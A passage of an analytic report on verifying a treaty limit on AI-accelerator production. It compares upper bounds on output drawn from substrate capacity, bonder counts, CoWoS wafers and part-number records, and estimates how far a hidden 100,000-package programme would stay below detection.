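Inspectors should therefore rely most on whichever input is limiting production. Substrates weren't the limit in 2025, when 16 percent of ABF capacity was idle, according to KGI. Bonders may become scarcer. Hsiao (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*, reports Hanmi's warning that demand could exceed supply from 2027. A shortage would leave fewer bonders idle, so a bound based on bonder capacity would be tighter.

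### The two bounds for 2025

The next table compares the bounds, starting with those that need the least access. All use 10 million accelerators as true output.

| Evidence for 2025 | Upper bound (millions) | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| World ABF capacity, as Blackwell-size substrates | 360 | 36 |
| All ABF pieces that Nan Ya PCB alone could make | 492 | 49 |
| Mounting bonders at rated speed | 298 | 30 |
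| Substrates sorted by size | 24–49 | 2.4–4.9 |
| CoWoS wafers, as Hopper-size packages | 20 | 2.0 |
| CoWoS wafers, with the correct package sizes | 11.5 | 1.15 |
| Substrates by part number, closing stock unknown | 11.9 | 1.19 |
| Substrates by part number, closing stock known | 10.3 | 1.03 |

The bound in the first row uses the highest estimate of world ABF capacity, 70 million build-up passes, with seven passes per panel, 36 substrates per panel and no rejects. AI's 18 percent share of capacity accounts for a factor of 5.7 in the slack. The remaining factor of about six comes from the generous estimates of capacity and yield, and from any error in the 10 million. Accelerators smaller than Blackwell would raise the bound.

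Total unit counts are an even worse measure, but sorting the substrates by size improves them a lot. The range of 2.4 to 4.9 comes from excluding PC substrates from KGI's and HSBC's 2025 shares. The upper end assumes that server and network substrates are half the size of accelerator substrates.

The bonder row uses the 34 machines in ASMPT's first two orders. It illustrates the formula but isn't a safe upper bound, because it leaves out older machines and other makers' machines. Some of the 34 may also not have been running in 2025. If these machines had mounted all 10 million modules, each would have averaged only 34 modules an hour. An inspector who relied on brochure speeds would therefore get a bonder bound about as loose as the one from ABF capacity.

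CoWoS capacity gives a better result because it reflects how fast production lines run on real products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5 percent of the total, which puts the total at about 644,000. The four designers used 87 percent of that, or about 561,000 wafers, so 10 million packages would average 18 per wafer.

But an inspector who didn't know the package sizes would have to assume smaller ones. About 31 interposers of Hopper's size fit on a wafer in straight rows and columns, which raises the bound to 20 million, and assuming an even smaller accelerator would raise it further.

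No one has published a world count of substrates by part number, so the last two rows are estimates. They assume that 97 percent of packages pass and that packaging plants end the year with eight weeks' supply of substrates. That stock affects the bound more than the failed packages do. Inspectors who can't see the stock would get a bound slightly looser than the best CoWoS figure.

The hypothesis that area capacity gives a looser bound than a bonder count, and part-number counts a tighter one, is therefore only partly right. Area capacity is clearly looser when inspectors have measured the bonders' speed on real modules or have a reliable figure for the line's capacity. If they have only brochure speeds, the two bounds are too close to rank, given the errors in both.

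Counting substrates by part number gives a better bound on accelerator production than an ordinary bonder count, as long as the records are complete and inspectors can check the stock. The substrate count requires no assumption about how fast bonders work or how many hours they run. Complete placement logs could give an equally good bound. In a quarter when packaging plants are running at full capacity, a good capacity figure may give a better bound than a substrate count if the substrate stock is unknown.

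Capacity forecasts can also become outdated. Epoch AI's benchmarks put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but Zeng reports a TSMC target of 125,000. An inspector who used the 90,000 figure would set the bound 28 percent too low if TSMC met that target.

A change in packaging could make wafer counts less useful. ASMPT's *Announcement Of 2026 Unaudited Interim Results* (2026) reports that the company has sent a leading logic customer a machine to test that places chips on panels. If packaging plants replaced interposer wafers with panels, inspectors would need a new conversion for bonding lines, but each package would still use one substrate.

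### A hidden programme of 100,000 packages a year

A state might try to hide a programme that makes 100,000 Rubin-size packages a year. With 20 positions per panel and a 70 percent yield, the programme would need about 7,140 panels a year, or 20 a day.

| What the programme needs in a year | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up passes, at eight per panel | 57,000 | 0.1% of estimated world capacity |
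| ABF | 34,000 m² | 0.2% of estimated world demand in 2025 |
| CoWoS wafers, at 18 packages each | 5,600 | 0.9% of world capacity in 2025 |
| Bonders for the interposer step | 1 | Busy for 2,200 hours at 500 an hour |
| Bonders for the mounting step | 1 | Busy for 2,500 hours at 40 an hour |
| HBM stacks, at eight per package | 800,000 | 11% of Samsung's December 2024 shipments to China |

A programme this small could not be detected with either capacity bound. Zhen Ding's Shenzhen plant alone had 323,000 unused passes in 2025, more than five times what the programme needs. Even at a yield of 30 percent, the programme would need only 46 panels a day. Rubin's larger interposer would probably require more wafers than the table shows, but these would still be a small share of the total.

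Two extra bonders would be just as hard to notice in the world total. They would cost about $2.5 million, and ASMPT alone has more than 500 installed. A state might not even need to buy them. If the two bonders in the treaty example can each mount 40 modules an hour, each would spend about 2,200 hours a year on the 175,000 declared placements. In the rest of the year, the two could mount another 526,000 modules, five times what the hidden programme needs.

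A part-number count can also miss a programme of 100,000 packages when it is applied to world totals. With output of 10 million packages and a slack of 1.03, about 300,000 would be unexplained, enough for three such programmes. Inspectors have to match the records for each part number and customer, where 100,000 missing substrates would stand out. If a maker shipped 150,000 substrates for a chip and its customer could show only 50,000 finished packages and no stock, inspectors would know to ask that customer about the other 100,000.

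This works only for substrates that appear in someone's records. A state with its own substrate plant could leave all 100,000 substrates out of its records, and inspectors would have to find the plant through film records or seized accelerators. Even a line that starts 20 panels a day needs laminators, laser drills, plating baths and test equipment, so inspectors would find it more easily by looking for the plant than for a gap in world capacity.

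HBM would be the hardest input to buy unnoticed. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that three companies control 97 percent of HBM wafer production. But it also reports that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million Samsung stacks before US controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That stock could supply a programme of this size for 16 years, if the memory stayed usable and nobody used it elsewhere.

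### Errors that the two bounds share

Agreement between two bounds is reassuring only if they would be wrong for different reasons. Capacity-based bounds share several assumptions about the package.

Suppose a designer splits a package with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks into two packages, each with one die and four stacks. The new substrate has roughly half the area, so about twice as many fit on a panel. Each package also needs five placements on the interposer instead of ten. An inspector who still assumed the old design would set both bounds at about half the correct level, so the bounds would agree even though both could be false. A part-number count would show the change because makers would ship twice as many substrates.

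| Mistake | Effect on the substrate bound | Effect on the bonder bound |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming packages are larger than they are | Too low, if based on capacity | Too low at the interposer step |
| Assuming too many packages fail final test | Too low, if the inspector subtracts failures | Too low |
| Missing a stockpile of substrates | Too low | None |
| Missing a substrate maker | Too low | None |
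| Underestimating bonder speed | None | Too low |
| Missing a bonder | None | Too low |

Inspectors can remove the shared yield error by assuming that every package passes. This loosens both bounds by only a few percent, because packaging yields are high. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 percent for the mature version of CoWoS. Yield in the substrate factory affects only a bound based on substrate capacity.

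Shared sources are harder to remove. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity benchmarks partly from SemiWiki and TrendForce, then compares its results with other figures from the same two outlets. Substrate estimates rely on similar brokers, consultants and trade publications. If estimates of both packaging and substrate demand used the same wrong forecast of Nvidia's production, their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

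Company accounts provide a better check. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory in 2025. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimated cost of making one chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, the same range that others had reported. This supports the cost estimate but doesn't test the CoWoS capacity figures.

Counting HBM can miss accelerators that counting substrates would include. Grunewald and Akula describe how Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it after import. An inspector who treated that memory as already used would miss the accelerators it later went into, but each of those accelerators would still need its own substrate.

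### Using both bounds

When both bounds are valid, true output can't exceed the lower of the two. In the hypothetical state, the substrate bound with allowances for uncounted makers and other designs was 210,000, just above the treaty's limit of 200,000. If placement logs from every mounting bonder give a bound of 175,000, inspectors must add the allowance of 5,000 for accelerators without an ordinary substrate, which might never pass through those bonders. The total of 180,000 is under the limit, so inspectors can confirm that the state complied.

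Relying on the lower bound has a cost. It is false whenever either bound is below true output. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of being false. If their errors are independent, the chance that the lower one is false is

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$$

or almost 10 percent. If both fail for exactly the same reasons, it stays at 5 percent.

Inspectors are in a much stronger position when both bounds are under the limit, because the state can then have broken the limit only if both bounds are false. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If their errors are fully shared, the chance is still 5 percent, so the second bound adds nothing. Inspectors who can do one more audit should therefore audit records that the first company doesn't control.

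The bonder bound can be much higher than the substrate bound without being suspicious. If a plant's two bonders could mount 700,000 modules in a year but it received 190,000 substrates, the bonders were probably idle most of the time. A substrate bound higher than the bonder bound needs an explanation. If the plant received 400,000 suitable substrates but its bonders could mount only 240,000 modules, at least 160,000 substrates must be in storage, scrapped or resold, or the plant has bonders that inspectors haven't seen.

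The most serious mismatch is a placement count higher than the number of substrates available. If the plant had 210,000 substrates, including its opening stock, but the logs record 230,000 placements at the mounting step, at least 20,000 placements can't have used the recorded substrates. They may have been test runs with dummy parts or work on other products, and the logs should show which recipe the machine used. If the recipes were all for accelerators, some substrates are missing from the records, and the substrate bound is false.

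Epoch AI's model contains a real example of a gap that pointed to a stockpile. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the four US designers left 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, unaccounted for. Samsung's December shipments to China account for about half to two-thirds of that gap, or roughly $1.3 to $1.7 billion. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter, after the export controls took effect.
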